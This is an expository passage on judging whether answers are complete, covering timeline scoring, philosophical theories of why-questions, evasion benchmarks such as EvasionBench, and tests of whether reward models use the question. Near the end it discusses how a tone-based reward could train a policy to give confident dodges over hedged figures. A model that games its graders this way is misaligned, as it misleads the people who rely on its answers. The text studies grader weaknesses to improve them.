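Suppose the analyst asks for the main events in the company's effort to reduce turnover, and the reference timeline contains these five:

- January 2024: exit interviews begin
- March 2024: the company hires recruiters
- June 2024: longer training begins
- January 2025: turnover starts to fall
- June 2025: turnover reaches 22%

The manager leaves out the exit interviews, puts the longer training in March 2024 and the recruiters in June 2024, and gets the last two events right.

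We ignore dates for now. The reply contains four of the five events, so its recall is 4/5 = 80%. All four events are real, so its precision is 4/4 = 100%. Four events form six pairs, and only the recruiters and the training are in the wrong order, so 5/6 = 83% of the pairs are correctly ordered. The table shows how these figures change when the reply changes.

| Reply | Recall | Precision | Pairs in order |
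|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's reply | 80% | 100% | 83% |
| The same, with the swap corrected | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with the exit interviews added | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| The same, with an invented wage rise added | 80% | 80% | 83% |

The missing interviews lower recall, but the swap and the invented wage rise don't. Only the invented wage rise lowers precision. The share of correctly ordered pairs counts only real events. The swap lowers it, but it would be 100% for a reply that named just two events in the right order.

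Date F1 also doesn't detect the swap. The reply contains four of the five reference dates and no others, so its date F1 is 0.89, the same as if the events were in the right order. The pairing method does better. It pairs entries with the same date without penalty, so it compares the recruiters with the training, which share few words. If the manager had dated all four events a year too late but in the right order, the order score would still be perfect.

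### How often language models get timelines wrong

Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025) measured omitted, misdated and misordered events separately in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*. They gave language models 40 published reports about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked for every clinical finding and its time. Clinicians had marked 3,229 events in the same reports. To score order, they calculated the share of event pairs in the right order for each report and took the median.

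| Model | Events found | Order score | Median error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 96.5% | 4 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 89.2% | 16 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 90.8% | 24 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 85.6% | 84 hours |

The smallest model missed almost half of the events but still ordered most of the others correctly. Removing the examples from Llama 3.3's instructions raised its order score to 94.0% but lowered the share of events it found to 64%. Noroozizadeh and Weiss warn that a high order score can mislead when a model finds fewer events or only those that are easy to order.

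Some of the missing events reflect disagreement about what to include. When two clinicians independently marked five other reports under the same guidelines, only 68% of their events matched. In the sample that the researchers checked, all 1,517 extracted events had support in the text. A more common error was giving a real event the wrong time, especially when the model had to work out the time from a chain of relative dates.

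The results in *CliniCIRCA* are similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 15,891 events from 52 discharge summaries and missed only one, but human reviewers found 608 errors in the dates and their labels, or about 4% of events. In 175 cases, the model gave too specific a time for something like a medicine the patient already took at home. A newer model acting as judge overlooked 169 of these.

Relations between intervals are harder, even for recent models. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models read stories and compared the starts and ends of pairs of events. The most popular answer among five models was right for 56% of the pairs, and no single model did better. The four main models most often erred on whether the first event had ended before the second began. An analyst faces the same question when working out whether the training had finished before turnover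 started to fall.

All these models were given the relevant text. Without it, they may fill gaps with whatever is familiar or plausible. When GPT-4.1 had to put 25 or 30 US presidents in order, it left out at least one name in more than half of the trials, according to *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025). It omitted James Polk and Andrew Jackson most often, and it often added recent presidents who weren't on the list.

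*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) gives the example of a customs allowance for airline crews, which rose from $100 to $300 and was later cut to $150. Without dated documents, all nine models tested put the amounts in order of size, as if the allowance had only increased. Eight of the nine got the order right when they were given the documents.

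## Complete answers to causal questions

Someone who asks "Why did turnover fall?" is asking for causes, and every event has far more causes than anyone could list. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused by a combination of an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, going back to the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis calls this whole structure the event's causal history.

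The partition theory could represent a why-question by giving each possible causal history its own cell. A complete answer would then have to identify one entire history, which nobody could know or state. Lewis concludes that every feasible answer to a why-question is partial, and that the line between enough information and too little is fuzzy.

Shaheen (2010) notes in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions* that theories of questions routinely leave out "why" because it is hard to say what a full answer would be. Shaheen argues that context can limit what counts as one. If the analyst is choosing among a few rival beliefs about the fall and can accept only one, those beliefs form a partition, and an answer is complete if it picks one of them. This requires someone to specify the rival beliefs first, which an analyst who simply asks "why" hasn't done.

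The asker's purpose can also lower the standard. A competitor who wants to copy the fall needs only one measure that works, so for them "why" is a mention-some question. An investor who wants to know whether the fall will last needs to know every major cause, especially any that may soon disappear.

### What the asker compares the event with

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines three parts of the question:

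- the topic P, which is the fact to be explained
- the contrast class X, which contains the topic and the alternatives that did not happen
- the relevance relation R, which determines what kind of reason counts

The word "why" can express different questions about the same fact. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they ask why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, the answer should give his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that "Because he was hungry" is a good answer for some contrasts but not for others.

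According to Lewis, a contrastive answer should leave out anything that would also have been part of the causal history of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. This answer leaves out that he liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, because that would also have been part of the causal history of a trip to any of the others.

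Suppose the company hired recruiters and lengthened its training, and the job market weakened, so staff had fewer jobs to leave for. The company's turnover then fell, but only because all three happened together. Rival firms also lengthened their training and faced the same job market, but they hired no recruiters and their turnover held steady.

| Cause | Explains why turnover fell rather than held steady | Explains why it fell here rather than at rival firms |
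|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Yes | Yes |
| Longer training | Yes | No |
| Weaker job market | Yes | No |

The manager's reply about recruiters and training leaves out one cause needed for the first comparison. For the comparison with rivals, it gives the whole answer but adds the training, which the rivals also had. An analyst who doesn't know what the rivals did can't tell whether the recruiters or the training explains the difference.

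The right answer also depends on the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the asker wants. "Why does blood circulate?" can mean "What makes it circulate?" (the heart pumps it) or "What is that good for?" (it brings oxygen to the tissues). Similarly, "Why did the company lengthen its training?" may be a request for the events that led to the decision or for its purpose.

Van Fraassen defines a direct answer as a statement that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that some relevant fact A is true. By this definition, a single relevant fact is enough for a complete answer. He judges the quality of the answer separately, by how probable A is, how strongly A favors the topic over the alternatives, and how the answer compares with other possible answers. He has no formula for combining these criteria and doubts that one would be worth having.

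The definition also shows when a why-question rests on a mistake. "Why did turnover fall here rather than at rival firms?" presupposes that turnover didn't fall at the rivals. If it fell there too, a good reply corrects the analyst before discussing causes.

The main objection is that this theory puts too few limits on relevance. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, trace it to Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, who argued that a purely pragmatic account can't include objective relations of relevance. Van Fraassen initially allows even a witch's spell to be the relevant kind of factor. He replies that answers are evaluated later, using accepted scientific theory, and that the spell would score low. But he admits he is less confident in his account of evaluation than in the rest of the theory. A grader who adopted only his definition of a direct answer would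 accept far too many answers.

### Causal history and the ideal text

Lewis bases relevance on facts about the world rather than on the conversation. He argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. This can be done by naming a cause, tracing a chain of causes, describing the general kind of process involved, or saying what was not a cause. So when the manager in the real earnings call answered "no" to the question about the wage increase, that answer was already part of an explanation.

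The thesis is very permissive. Lewis accepts that a doctor who explains a patient's sleep by saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, conveys a little information. It rules out the possibility that opium does nothing and that merchants secretly give patients a real sleeping drug. But Lewis doesn't claim that all such information is equally valuable, and he lists seven ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory:

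1. The information is false.
2. There is too little of it, or it leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another.
3. The speaker had no good reason to believe it.
4. The listener already knew it.
5. It concerns a part of the causal history that the listener isn't interested in.
6. It comes in a form that is hard to absorb or believe.
7. It leaves a listener's existing mistake uncorrected.

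A grader can detect only some of these faults from the answer alone. It needs to know about the listener to detect stale news or an uncorrected mistake, and about the speaker to detect a lucky guess.

Lewis also quotes the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who distinguished two senses of "explanation". An explanation can be an act, which takes time and has an audience, or it can be something that people know or discover. A manager can therefore finish explaining the fall in turnover while leaving most of the explanation, in the second sense, unstated.

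Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, describes a full explanation as an ideal explanatory text. This text would contain every link in the network of causes that led to the event, the laws that govern those links, and a detailed account of the mechanisms. It would be infinite if time had no beginning, so nobody could write it down. A real answer is explanatory to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what this text contains.

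For example, "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives one central part of the ideal text. The rest would describe radioactive decay and how the counter works. Railton places such answers on a continuum, with no sharp line between explanations and other statements. He admits that he has no adequate theory of the information involved, and that even a remark about how many words the ideal text contains would count as slightly explanatory.

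Railton's account is useful for grading because he doesn't expect anyone to produce the whole text. On his view, people understand an event to the extent that they could in principle supply any part of its text. A grader could test this with follow-up questions. A manager who understands the fall in turnover should be able to say what the recruiters did differently and which staff stopped leaving, even if their first answer was short.

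Railton and Lewis still disagree about whether laws are part of an explanation, though Lewis thinks this makes little practical difference. They agree that some contrastive questions have no answer. Railton imagines a herbicide that leaves a plant only a 5% chance of surviving the day, and the plant survives. If the outcome was truly random, the explanation is that the plant had that chance and happened to survive. There is no further reason why it survived rather than died, so a grader who demanded one would reward a made-up reason.

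### Explanation relative to what the asker knows

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) formally defines an explanation as a fact that the asker doesn't know for certain but that would be a cause of the event if it were true. The condition that the asker doesn't already know the fact reflects Lewis's complaint about stale news.

They describe the world with a structural model, which is a set of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. A context fixes all the background factors and therefore the value of every variable. Let K be the set of contexts that the asker considers possible, and let φ be the event to be explained. The statement X = x, which may give the values of several variables at once, explains φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

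- **EX1:** φ is true in every context in K.
- **EX2:** X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true.
- **EX3:** No smaller part of X = x meets EX2.
- **EX4:** X = x is true in at least one context in K and false in at least one other.

Roughly, X = x is a sufficient cause of the outcome φ if both are true and changing X would have prevented φ. The test may also include changing some other variables, within limits, which matters when an event had a backup cause. If either of two matches alone would have burned down a forest, both are causes of the fire, although removing only one would not have prevented it.

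Now apply the definition to turnover. Let R = 1 if the company hired recruiters, T = 1 if it lengthened training, J = 1 if the job market weakened, and F = 1 if turnover fell. Suppose, unlike in the comparison with rivals, that the two measures work only together, while a weak job market is enough by itself:

F = 1 if and only if (R = 1 and T = 1) or J = 1

An analyst knows this equation and knows that turnover fell, but nothing else. Five contexts are then possible. The probabilities are the analyst's own.

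| Context | Recruiters | Longer training | Weak job market | Probability | Causes of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 0.4 | Recruiters, training |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | All three |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 | Job market |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | Job market |
| E | No | No | Yes | 0.2 | Job market |

The manager replies that the company hired recruiters and lengthened training, so X = x is "R = 1 and T = 1". The reply meets all four conditions:

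1. Turnover fell in all five contexts, so EX1 holds.
2. The reply is true in A and B. In A, turnover would not have fallen without the two measures. In B, the same is true if we also suppose that the job market had stayed strong. EX2 therefore holds.
3. "Recruiters" alone fails EX2 because of context C, where the company hired recruiters but the job market caused the fall. "Training" alone fails because of D. Neither half is enough, so EX3 holds.
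4. The reply is true in A and false in E, so it is news to the analyst and EX4 holds.

"The job market weakened" also meets the conditions. The definition identifies what would explain the fall if it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that it is easy to also require that the explanation be true.

The answer depends on what the analyst already knows. If the company has already announced the longer training, only A, B and D remain. "We hired recruiters" is then a full explanation, and mentioning the training adds nothing. If the analyst also knows that the job market stayed strong, only A remains. No statement can then meet EX4, because the analyst already knows why turnover fell.

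What counts as a full explanation also depends on the equation. If either measure were enough by itself, "We hired recruiters" would be a full explanation even for the analyst who knew nothing about the training.

Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations, which fail EX2 in some contexts. The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that the actual context is not one of these, given that X = x is true. With the original equation, "We hired recruiters" is true in A, B and C (total probability 0.6) and is a cause in A and B (total probability 0.5), so its goodness is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The goodness of "We lengthened training" is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. "We hired recruiters" is therefore the manager's best single fragment.

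So far the analyst has known the equation. Real analysts often don't, so Halpern and Pearl's general version adds a statement about how the causes work. For someone who doesn't know what asbestos does, an explanation of a worker's lung cancer has to include the link between asbestos and cancer. But read strictly, the general version still requires that the analyst not already know that X = x. It therefore doesn't cover an analyst who knows about the recruiters and the training and lacks only the link to turnover, although Halpern and Pearl's introduction describes such a case.

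The definition also doesn't allow "either the recruiters or the training, but I don't know which", although people often say such things and learn from them. Halpern and Pearl exclude these answers because otherwise almost any long list of possible causes would qualify. They remedy this by adding a variable to the model for "the company took at least one measure", so the analyst can have an explanation without knowing which measure it was.

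But adding variables can also create explanations from nothing. If a television sometimes has no picture for unknown reasons, the model may contain no explanation of the blank screen until someone adds a variable that names those unknown reasons. Halpern and Pearl compare this to inventing gods to explain mysterious events. A manager does something similar by attributing the fall in turnover to "better retention dynamics". The definition doesn't rule out such explanations, because it takes the model as given.

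Halpern and Pearl also leave to further work the question of how to balance an explanation's goodness against its probability. Adding detail to an explanation can raise its goodness but never its probability. In the table, "the job market weakened" and "recruiters and training" both have a goodness of 1, but the first has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5.

### Missing mechanisms, unranked factors and correlates

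A causal answer can be true and still fall short in three common ways, and each needs a different correction.

**An answer can name a cause without a mechanism.** "Turnover fell because we hired recruiters" identifies a cause but doesn't explain how the recruiters made employees more likely to stay. Perhaps they rejected applicants who disliked shift work, or filled vacancies faster and so reduced everyone's overtime. The difference matters to an analyst who wants to know whether the effect will last. But an answer doesn't always need a mechanism. An analyst who has seen hiring recruiters reduce turnover at other companies may only need to hear that this company did the same.

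**It can list factors without saying which mattered.** Suppose the manager names recruiters, training, free lunches, a new logo and a staff newsletter. Even if all five are real, the analyst doesn't know whether they all reduced turnover or only one did. In Lewis's terms, the list leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another. A longer list would look more thorough but make this problem worse.

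**An answer can give correlates instead of causes.** Suppose the company has 100 offices, and head office sent new coffee machines mostly to those that had lengthened their training. Turnover fell in 61% of the offices with new machines and 32% of those without. The manager credits the coffee, but the longer training could explain the difference.

| Offices | Turnover fell, with new machine | Turnover fell, without new machine |
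|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 24 of 32 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Old training | 3 of 12 (25%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| All | 27 of 44 (61%) | 18 of 56 (32%) |

Among offices with the same training, the machines make no difference. Philosophers say that training screens off the machines from the fall:

P(fall | training and machine) = P(fall | training)

In a real case that van Fraassen discusses, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Each department admitted women and men at about the same rate, so the department was a better explanation of a rejection than the applicant's sex.

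However, a factor that is screened off can still be a cause rather than a mere correlate. If a larger budget caused the company to lengthen training, knowing about the training may make the budget statistically irrelevant too, even though the budget is an earlier cause. Van Fraassen recognizes this problem for chains of events and concludes only that an answer that screens off another is better in some respect.

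Halpern and Pearl argue that no combination of probabilities can solve the problem without information about causes. A falling barometer makes rain much more likely, so a purely probabilistic measure gives it high explanatory power. Their measure gives it none, because forcing the barometer to rise would not stop the rain. The corresponding test for the coffee machines is whether turnover would have stayed higher if the company had not bought them.

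### Turning a list of actions into a complete answer

If the analyst takes the manager's reply about recruiters and training as a claim about causes, it is a partial answer to "why", because it rules out explanations in which neither measure mattered. To complete the answer for an analyst who wants to know why turnover fell rather than held steady, the manager should say that these actions caused the fall, explain how if the analyst doesn't know, and mention any other major cause, such as the job market. For example:

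"Turnover fell because fewer new staff quit in their first month. The recruiters turned away people who didn't want shift work, and the longer training prepared the rest for it. The job market hardly changed."

If the analyst asks how much each action contributed, the answer also needs a figure for each. These figures can be hard to define even when the manager knows exactly what would have happened in every case. Suppose annual turnover would have been as follows:

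| Measures taken | Turnover |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Recruiters only | 28% |
| Training only | 27% |
| Both | 22% |

The recruiters alone would have reduced turnover by two points and the training alone by three, but together they reduced it by eight. The other three points come from the combination. If we add the recruiters first, they get credit for two points and the training for six. If we add the training first, it gets three and the recruiters get five. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives 3.5 points to the recruiters and 4.5 to the training.

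The averages are useful for dividing a bonus between two departments. They would mislead someone who wants to cancel the recruiters, because turnover would then rise from 22% to 27%. A complete answer therefore has to state what the shares measure. It could also give the four figures and let the analyst calculate whichever share they need.

Managers rarely know all four figures, because only one of the four cases happened. They can estimate the others by comparing offices that introduced only one measure, as long as those offices were similar in other ways. A manager without such a comparison should say the company can't separate the effects.

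### Grading causal answers from language models

A grader of causal answers has to decide how many causes are enough. In *CommonWhy* (2026), a dataset of why-questions for testing the commonsense reasoning of language models, each question can have several reference explanations, but a correct answer needs to be logically equivalent to only one of them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judges the answers because having people check every one would cost too much.

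This rule treats "why" as a mention-some question. That is reasonable when the question asks for any plausible cause of an everyday event, and it avoids penalizing a model for choosing a different cause from the one an annotator preferred. But it can't measure whether an answer covers the causes that mattered most. If the references for the fall in turnover were "the recruiters chose better applicants" and "longer training prepared new staff", either one would earn full marks, even if it accounted for only a small part of the fall.

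The dataset's other measures don't fill this gap. Several compare an answer with each reference explanation and keep the highest score, so an answer can again do well by matching a single cause. Another measure, FActScore, splits an answer into small claims and calculates the share that an outside source of knowledge supports. Consider this answer:

"The company installed coffee machines in 44 offices. Turnover fell in 27 of them."

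Both claims are true, so the answer would get a perfect FActScore if the source contained the company's records, even though it names only a correlate. The judge should catch this mistake when comparing the answer with the reference causes, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately instead of averaging them.

A judge can also be too generous if it looks for related ideas instead of a causal claim. Recruiters, training and turnover are related, so a reply that mentions all three resembles an explanation whether or not the measures had any effect. *CausalFlip* (2026) is a benchmark designed to test whether language models can judge causation rather than just match related meanings.

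Structural models allow a stricter check of answers, because a program can calculate the correct explanation from the equations. For example, using the turnover equation above, a tester could ask the same question twice, changing only whether the analyst already knows about the training. "We hired recruiters" should count as complete only when the analyst already knows about the training. A judge that grades this answer the same both times fails to account for what the analyst knows.

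## How judges and reward models treat specific answers that miss the question

A grader that uses the question should score the manager's reply about recruiters and training much higher for "What did you do about turnover?" than for "By how much did turnover fall?" A grader that relies mainly on the reply will give it similar scores for both. Researchers have studied this problem by comparing models' labels with people's labels on real evasive answers, and by deleting or swapping the question in a reward model's input.

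### The labels in EvasionBench

Ma and colleagues published EvasionBench, their collection of answers from earnings calls, in January 2026 and revised it in February. An answer is labeled direct if it addresses the core of the question, intermediate if it gives related information but sidesteps the core, and fully evasive if it doesn't address the question at all.

The January version includes the written rules behind these labels. Annotators have to find the "primary ask", which is usually the part of the question that requests something concrete, such as a number, a date or a cause. They then judge the answer against that request and ignore how long or confident it sounds. The guidelines give three replies to a question about the expected profit margin for the fourth quarter:

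| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "We expect it to be 32%." | Direct |
| "We expect margins to improve relative to Q3." | Intermediate |
| "We are focused on driving long-term shareholder value." | Fully evasive |

Under the rules, an answer without a number can't be labeled direct if the analyst explicitly asked for one. It is fully evasive if the executive refuses to give the number or postpones it, and intermediate if it contains a concrete substitute that gives the analyst some information about the missing figure. A direct answer doesn't always need a number, though. If the analyst proposes a number and asks whether it is right, "that's reasonable" is normally direct.

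The guidelines for human annotators describe almost exactly the case of the recruiters reply, "answering 'what happened' when asked 'how much'", and class it as intermediate. The instructions for the models are less clear, because they list answering a different question as a sign of full evasion. Neither allows the label "direct" for this reply.

The intermediate label therefore combines partial answers with replies that don't qualify as partial answers, which the partition theory separates. For a "how much" question, "We expect margins to improve" is a partial answer, but a list of new recruiters is not. A developer who gave half credit for every intermediate answer would reward both equally.

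### How models and people applied the labels

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash independently labeled the training answers for the January version and agreed on about 83% of them. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.5 chose between the two labels after reading a short reason for each, without being told which model had written which. It picked its own label about 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues accept that a third model would have been a safer judge.

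They used 30,000 of these answers, 10,000 for each label, to train Eva-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters. Training raised its accuracy on 1,000 test answers from 56.2% to 81.3%. A version trained only on Claude's labels reached 78.9%, but its training set also contained different answers, so the second annotator and the judge may not explain the whole difference. Ma and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 84.9% for the revised Eva-4B. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

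One finance expert labeled the test answers, and a second independently labeled 100 of them. Their agreement was 0.835 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure doesn't measure how well a model agrees with the experts. The January version also reports that the experts chose the same label for 86% of the answers. With three labels, that would normally give a kappa of about 0.79, so one of the figures may be slightly wrong.

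The experts agreed on 95.5% of direct answers and 91.2% of fully evasive ones, but on only 74.3% of intermediate ones. A list of actions in reply to "how much" should be labeled intermediate, which is the label people find hardest to apply. Most of the test answers were labeled by only one expert, so a second expert might have agreed with Eva-4B on some of its apparent errors.

EvasionBench also leaves out some very short answers. When Ma and colleagues extracted new material from the transcripts, they kept only answers longer than 30 characters, which would have excluded "By eight percentage points." (27 characters). Researchers can use EvasionBench to test how a classifier treats a long answer without a figure, but it contains few of the short, complete answers that the long one would be compared with in training.

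### Specific actions in place of a number

The error most relevant to the recruiters reply appears in the revised version's analysis. Some analysts had asked "how much", and the executives had replied with specific actions. Eva-4B labeled these replies direct, but the human annotators labeled them intermediate because they gave no number.

In the real exchange about recruiters and training, by contrast, a list of actions was a direct answer because the analyst had asked what the company did. Eva-4B wrongly treated similar content as a direct answer to a different kind of question.

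The wording of the labels may have contributed. The January version defines a direct answer as one that addresses the core question with specific information, and its examples include "concrete commitments". A list of actions is specific and often sounds like a commitment, so it can seem to fit this definition without addressing the core question. In that version, the prompt for Eva-4B also gave only the question and answer and asked for a label, without the detailed rules, so the model had to infer the rule about missing numbers from its training examples. If most of the specific answers in those examples were direct, the model could easily have learned to treat specific answers as direct. Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

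They also don't report how often the error occurred, though their other figures set an upper limit. The revised Eva-4B made 152 errors, of which 145 (95.4%) confused neighboring labels. Another type of error, described below, accounts for about 79 (52% of all errors). That leaves at most 66, or about 43%, and the true number could be much smaller because these 66 also include every confusion between intermediate and fully evasive answers.

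### Clear answers with hedges

Eva-4B made the opposite error more often. In about 79 cases, an executive answered the question but hedged, and Eva-4B treated the answer as evasive. For example, an executive who says "I think it was about eight points, but we're still checking" has given the figure and been honest about the uncertainty.

The guidelines make it easy to mistake a hedged but specific answer for an intermediate one. They list phrases such as "I think" and "it's possible" as warning signs of an intermediate answer, along with giving a range instead of a point. A person can notice the warning sign and still see that the answer gives the figure, but a classifier that has learned to associate the phrase with the label may label the answer intermediate anyway.

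Eva-4B would make both errors if it relied partly on how definite an answer sounds. The table uses invented replies to "By how much did turnover fall?"

| Reply | Correct label | Label based on tone |
|---|---|---|
| "It fell by eight percentage points last year." | Direct | Direct |
| "I think it was about eight points, but we're still checking." | Direct | Intermediate |
| "We hired twelve recruiters in March and doubled the training." | Intermediate | Direct |
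| "We may have made some progress on hiring." | Intermediate | Intermediate |

Judging by tone gives the right label in two of the four cases, and the two mistakes rank the wrong replies highest. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for "direct" and 0 for everything else, the confident list of recruiters would get 1 and the hedged figure would get 0. Training could then push the policy to drop both the figure and the honest doubt.

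EvasionBench doesn't show that this happens. Executives gave these answers while speaking to investors, not while trying to satisfy a classifier. Eva-4B sorts answers into three groups, and Ma and colleagues didn't use it as a reward model. Their results show that a model trained for the task and given the question can still classify concrete detail as an answer when it isn't one.

### Nine kinds of evasion in presidential interviews

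Politicians evade questions more often than most people. The psychologist Peter Bull found that they explicitly answered 39% to 46% of the questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for people who weren't politicians. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition called CLARITY, in which 41 teams built systems to detect such evasion. The training data was 3,445 question-answer pairs from interviews with four US presidents, and the final test used 237 new pairs.

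The systems had to sort each answer in two ways. The coarse labels were clear reply, ambivalent and clear non-reply. The fine labels named nine types of answer:

| Coarse label | Fine labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, partial, dodging, deflection |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

These labels distinguish some answers that EvasionBench groups together. "By more than five points" would be a partial answer, while the reply about recruiters would probably be a deflection or a dodge. "Nobody has measured it" would count as claiming ignorance.

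The best system had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the coarse labels and 0.68 on the fine ones. The organizers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained, scored 0.68 on both. So no team beat the baseline on the fine labels, and the second-best team scored 0.61, even though a label counted as correct if it matched any annotator's choice.

People also find it hard to classify answers that stay on the subject without clearly settling the question. The annotators almost always agreed when separating clear replies from clear non-replies (kappa 0.97), but they agreed less when separating clear replies from ambivalent ones (0.71), and less still when separating general replies from implicit ones (0.43).

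The winning team's system classified each answer as one of the nine types and then looked up the matching coarse label, rather than predicting it directly. When its confidence was low, it sometimes reconsidered the answer using instructions written for the labels it was likely to confuse. Four of the top seven teams derived their coarse labels from the fine ones. According to Thomas and colleagues, teams that handled the two tasks separately tended to score between 0.72 and 0.80. This suggests that a judge may do better if it has to state how an answer misses the question before deciding whether it does. But the teams also used different models and prompts, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

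### Listeners who miss a dodge

People who hear an answer once, without being told to check it, are easier to fool than trained annotators. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton ran four studies of speakers who answered a different question from the one asked. When the two questions were similar, listeners often failed to notice. They noticed more often when the questions were very different, when the researchers directed their attention to the answer's relevance, and when the question stayed visible while the speaker talked.

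Rogers and Norton argue that listeners are normally busy deciding whether they like the speaker. In one study, listeners gave better ratings to a speaker who fluently answered a similar question than to one who answered the actual question but stumbled. Eva-4B's two errors follow the same pattern: it accepted confident answers to a similar question and marked down hesitant answers to the right one.

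The resemblance may have different causes, since a language model has the question in its input the whole time and isn't forming a first impression of a politician. The experiments matter more for rewards based on human preference, because someone who simply picks the better of two chatbot responses is in much the same position as Rogers and Norton's listeners. If that person prefers a fluent dodge, the reward model learns to score it higher, and checking the model's accuracy against such choices won't reveal the problem.

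### Reward models without the question

Removing the question is a more direct way to test whether a reward model uses it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model scored them, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. They then repeated the scoring with the problem deleted, and again with a problem that belonged to another solution.

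The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of problems. An outcome model scores the solution as a whole, while a process model scores each step.

| Reward model | Not used | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (process), best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B (process), best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
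| Llama 8B (outcome), best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B (process), best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The smaller Skywork model lost only 0.4 points when the question was deleted. Removing half of the solution's steps usually lowered performance more than removing the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and depend much less on understanding the problem than people had assumed.

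However, the 0.4-point drop is small partly because this reward model raised the score by only 2.1 points. Deleting the question therefore removed about a fifth of its benefit. The Llama outcome model raised the score by 10.4 points with the question and lost 3.0 of them, or 29%, without it. These models kept most of their benefit without the question, but the two Llama models clearly performed worse.

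The last column fits less well with the claim that the question hardly matters. When the Llama outcome model was given the wrong question, the solutions it chose were correct slightly less often than with no reward model. A model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions whichever question it was given. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the problems with random ones. This changed the scores even more than substituting a completely different problem did, especially on a set of school-level problems. The reward models were evidently comparing the numbers in the problem with those in the solution.

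### Reward models with the wrong question

Newer tests with everyday prompts also find that reward models can detect when a response doesn't match its prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is mainly about selecting good training data with reward models, but it also reports tests that scored responses under prompts they weren't written for. These tests used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, and six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters.

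They scored every response under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. They then tried three related prompts that a language model had written to ask for something else. The table shows how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four random ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. It also shows how far the average score fell under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations of the original scores.

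| Reward model | Own prompt scored highest | Fall with a random prompt | Fall with a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |

These are large effects. A fall of three standard deviations would take a response from the top of the usual range to below average. Three language models acting as judges on an older set of prompts also scored random mismatches lower, by 2.06 to 2.92 standard deviations.

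Some prompts get higher scores whatever the response, so a wrong prompt might lower a score for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every response with the same polite sentence. The original prompts then did no better than the random ones, so the preference for them must have come from their match with the response. But for the Llama-based Skywork model and DPA, the original prompts still beat the related ones more often than chance, so part of the fall in the last column for those two models reflects the prompts themselves.

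The training method also affected how well a reward model detected a mismatch. The researchers trained their own small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same pairs of responses. Random prompts lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations in models trained to predict people's ratings, and by about 2.0 in models trained only to predict which response people preferred. A possible reason, which the experiment doesn't establish, is that both responses in a pair usually attempt the question, so choosing between them teaches a model little about responses that don't.

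Five of the six models in the table expect a special marker at the end of the text. Leaving it out shrank the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of those five. A small formatting mistake could therefore make a reward model's scores depend much less on the question without the developer noticing.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

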